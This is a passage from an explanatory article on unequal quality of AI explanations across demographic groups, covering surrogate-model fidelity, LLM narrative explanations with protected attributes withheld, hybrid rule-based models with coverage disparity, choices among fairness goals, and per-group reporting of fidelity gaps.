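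A third approach, FairX, described in the survey by Popoola and Sheppard, penalises a network during training if its explanation would change with a person's group. This makes explanations more alike across groups, which could help against a model that treats groups differently, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

### Choosing the language model and the prompt

For narrative explanations, an organisation can pay for a more faithful language model or remove protected attributes from the prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that each measure removes disparities that the other does not.

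A faithful model doesn't present one to five years of work experience as a drawback, so it no longer matters that more women than men in the Saudi data have that much experience. Withholding sex doesn't prevent this mistake because the years of experience are still in the prompt. Withholding a sex or race label does prevent reactions to the label itself, such as the disclaimers about race and the less positive tone for boys. Both of those examples came from the most faithful models in the study, so using a better model won't reliably prevent them.

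Only the two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-4.1, with the attributes withheld, showed no significant disparity between groups. This is encouraging, but many of the groups had only about 50 people. When two groups of that size are compared on a percentage near 50%, the difference must be at least 28 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Withholding attributes can make a weaker model's explanations less accurate. Some of the Saudi employees had received outside job offers, but gpt-4o-mini sometimes replaced this fact with the most common value among accepted employees. Its explanations then described them as having few such offers and said they might lack confidence in their current role. This happened in 6 of 38 cases when the attributes were disclosed and in 20 when they were withheld. Across all the features mentioned, withholding the attributes reduced the share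 of correct values for women from 95.6% to 84.2%.

The best combination also costs more and makes the text less personal. It may require sending applicants' data to an outside provider. A small model can run on the lender's own computers but makes more mistakes. Checking each letter before sending it may be cheaper. A program can detect a wrong value, direction or rank because it contradicts the prompt. A lender could use something like the study's extraction method to find faulty letters and send them back for rewriting.

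Some differences between groups are worth keeping. In the law-school data, narratives mentioned an applicant's undergraduate grade more often if it was above the average for accepted applicants, and women more often had such grades. Van den Bulck and colleagues consider the resulting difference legitimate personalisation because it reflects each applicant's own record.

### Replacing the black box

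An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, has no fidelity gap because people can read the model itself. The usual objection is that it predicts less accurately. In the experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues, though, the logistic regressions ranked people about as well as the neural networks, or better:

| Dataset | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, neural network |
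|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Law school | 88.8% | 82.9% |
| Intensive care | 80.6% | 78.4% |
| Reoffending | 72.5% | 71.8% |

On Adult, the network gained 0.7 points of AUROC but came with a 20.6-point gap in LIME's agreement. An organisation with tabular data should at least try a readable model before it tries to explain an unreadable one. However, on the law-school data, the logistic regression had a demographic parity gap of 25.9 points, compared with 13.7 for the network, and its accuracy was ten points lower. A simple model can miss a pattern that holds in only one group, which moves the inequality from the explanations to the predictions. Most people would also struggle to understand a formula with 49 coefficients.

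A hybrid model is a compromise that applies readable rules to some people and a black-box model to the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that predicts reoffending. Its three rules cover people aged 30 or over with no prior offences, those aged 24 to 30 with more than five, and those aged 30 or over with one to three. A random forest handles everyone else, so a 22-year-old can never get a decision from a rule.

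The researchers call the share of a group that the rules cover its interpretability coverage, and define

coverage disparity = highest group coverage − lowest group coverage

If the rules cover 80% of women and 40% of men, the disparity is 40 points. They also measure how arbitrary the allocation is for each person. Many hybrid models may be almost equally accurate but cover different people. If the rules cover a person in a share s of these models,

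arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|

A person whom the rules cover in half of the models scores 1, and one whom they cover in 90% or 10% scores 0.2.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested four ways of building hybrid models on COMPAS, Adult and an employment dataset, grouping people by age, gender and race. They retrained each configuration on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and kept the models whose accuracy was within about 1% of the best. In several cases the gap in coverage between groups approached 100 percentage points, so the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With one method on COMPAS, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other racial groups.

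Both problems were worst when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. The disparity was largest there partly because very low or very high coverage limits how large it can be. With two equally large groups, rules that cover 10% of people can produce a disparity of at most 20 percentage points, while rules that cover 50% can produce one of 100.

For two of the methods, the researchers limited the disparity by having the search algorithm reject any list of rules whose coverage differed by more than 5 points between groups in the training data. This greatly reduced the disparity on new data, with almost no loss of accuracy and only slightly longer lists. These small trade-offs make sense because there were many almost equally accurate models to choose from.

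The decisions often became fairer too. In the COMPAS models where rules decided most cases, tightening the limit from 25 to 5 points reduced the gap between the detection rates for male and female reoffenders from about 25 to 18 points. But the limit didn't make it less arbitrary which individuals got a readable decision. Even when two groups have equal coverage, chance variation in the training data can determine which of their members get one.

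### Equality, the worst-off group or a minimum standard

These remedies pursue different goals. GESD-based training and the limit on coverage disparity aim for equality, while the settings for Just Train Twice maximise fidelity for the worst-off group. An organisation could also set a minimum that every group must reach. The goals can lead to different choices, as in this example with 9,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B:

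| Surrogate | Fidelity for A | Fidelity for B | People whose decision it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 85% | 420 |
| Robust | 90% | 87% | 1,030 |
| Crude | 80% | 80% | 2,000 |

A lender that wants equality would choose the crude surrogate, even though it is worse for both groups than either alternative. GESD can also favor explanations that are worse for both groups. Average stabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a GESD of 0.1, while 0.6 and 0.6 give zero, the best possible score. FEU rewards accurate predictions, but none of its three objectives rewards stable explanations overall, so its search could equalize stability by lowering it for both groups.

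Narrowing the gap by making explanations worse would harm people. If the hypothetical hospital degraded the men's explanations to match the women's, wrong diagnoses among men would rise from 8 to 14 in 100, and no woman would be better off.

Balagopalan and colleagues cite research in which equalising the accuracy of predictions tended to leave everyone worse off. They suspect a similar trade-off for explanations and suggest maximising fidelity for the worst-off group instead. This rules out choosing a surrogate that is worse for every group, but it allows large losses for other groups in exchange for a small gain for the worst-off one. In the table, the robust surrogate best meets this goal, even though it corrects the explanations of 20 people in group B and makes those of 630 people in group A wrong.

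With a minimum of 85%, both the ordinary and the robust surrogate would be acceptable, and the lender could choose the one with fewer errors. Setting a minimum seems the best default, although it permits a large gap above that level. Equality matters more where people compete. A patient loses nothing when another patient gets a better explanation, but if a university has a fixed number of places, better explanations that help one group win more appeals partly disadvantage the other group.

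The minimum also needs a suitable measure. On Adult, the useless surrogate that predicts a low income for everybody reaches 91% agreement for women and 75% for men, so it would pass a minimum of 85% for women, while the same minimum would be much harder to meet for men. AUROC avoids this problem because a surrogate that gives everyone the same score gets only 50%. Another option is to require a set improvement over the useless surrogate in each group.

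### Reporting the gaps that remain

None of these remedies reliably closes the gap, so organisations need to tell people how large it is. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend measuring fidelity separately for each group and choosing the measure with care. A useful report would also include the number of people tested and the uncertainty, as in this invented example:

| Group | People tested | Fidelity | 95% interval |
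|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 to 60 | 2,000 | 94% | 93–95% |
| Over 60 | 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |
| Under 25 | 60 | 88% | 78–94% |

If the minimum fidelity is 85%, the two older groups clearly pass. The result for the youngest group is inconclusive, so the lender should test the surrogate on more people in that group. Testing fidelity is easier than testing the model's accuracy, because fidelity depends only on the outputs of the model and the surrogate. The lender doesn't have to wait to see who repays, and it can include applicants it refused.

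Such a table can't show whether readers understand the explanations, so the six-step audit that Popoola and Sheppard propose adds a check with human readers to its automated measures.

Balagopalan and colleagues also want users to know about the weaknesses of the explanations they receive. A warning for a whole group would be too broad. If fidelity is 90% for people over 60, nine in ten of the warnings would accompany explanations that match the model's decision. With LIME, software can check each case by comparing the formula with the model for that applicant and for a few realistic changes, such as a loan six months shorter. It could then show a loan officer where the two disagree. A general caution might achieve little, since the bias display that Daish and colleagues tested improved the fairness of decisions only marginally over the recommendations alone.

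If the disagreement is too large, the lender can withhold the explanation. But this can turn a gap in quality into a gap in access. Suppose the lender withholds explanations from 50 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men. The remaining explanations may be equally good for both sexes, but men are four times as likely to get none. The lender should report the share it withholds from each group, as Jabbar Zare and colleagues do with coverage.

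A loan officer can work without an explanation, but an applicant may have a legal right to one and needs a replacement. One option is a counterfactual, tested by running the changed application through the model. If the model rejects a 48-month loan but approves a 24-month one with everything else unchanged, the lender can tell the applicant so without relying on a surrogate model.
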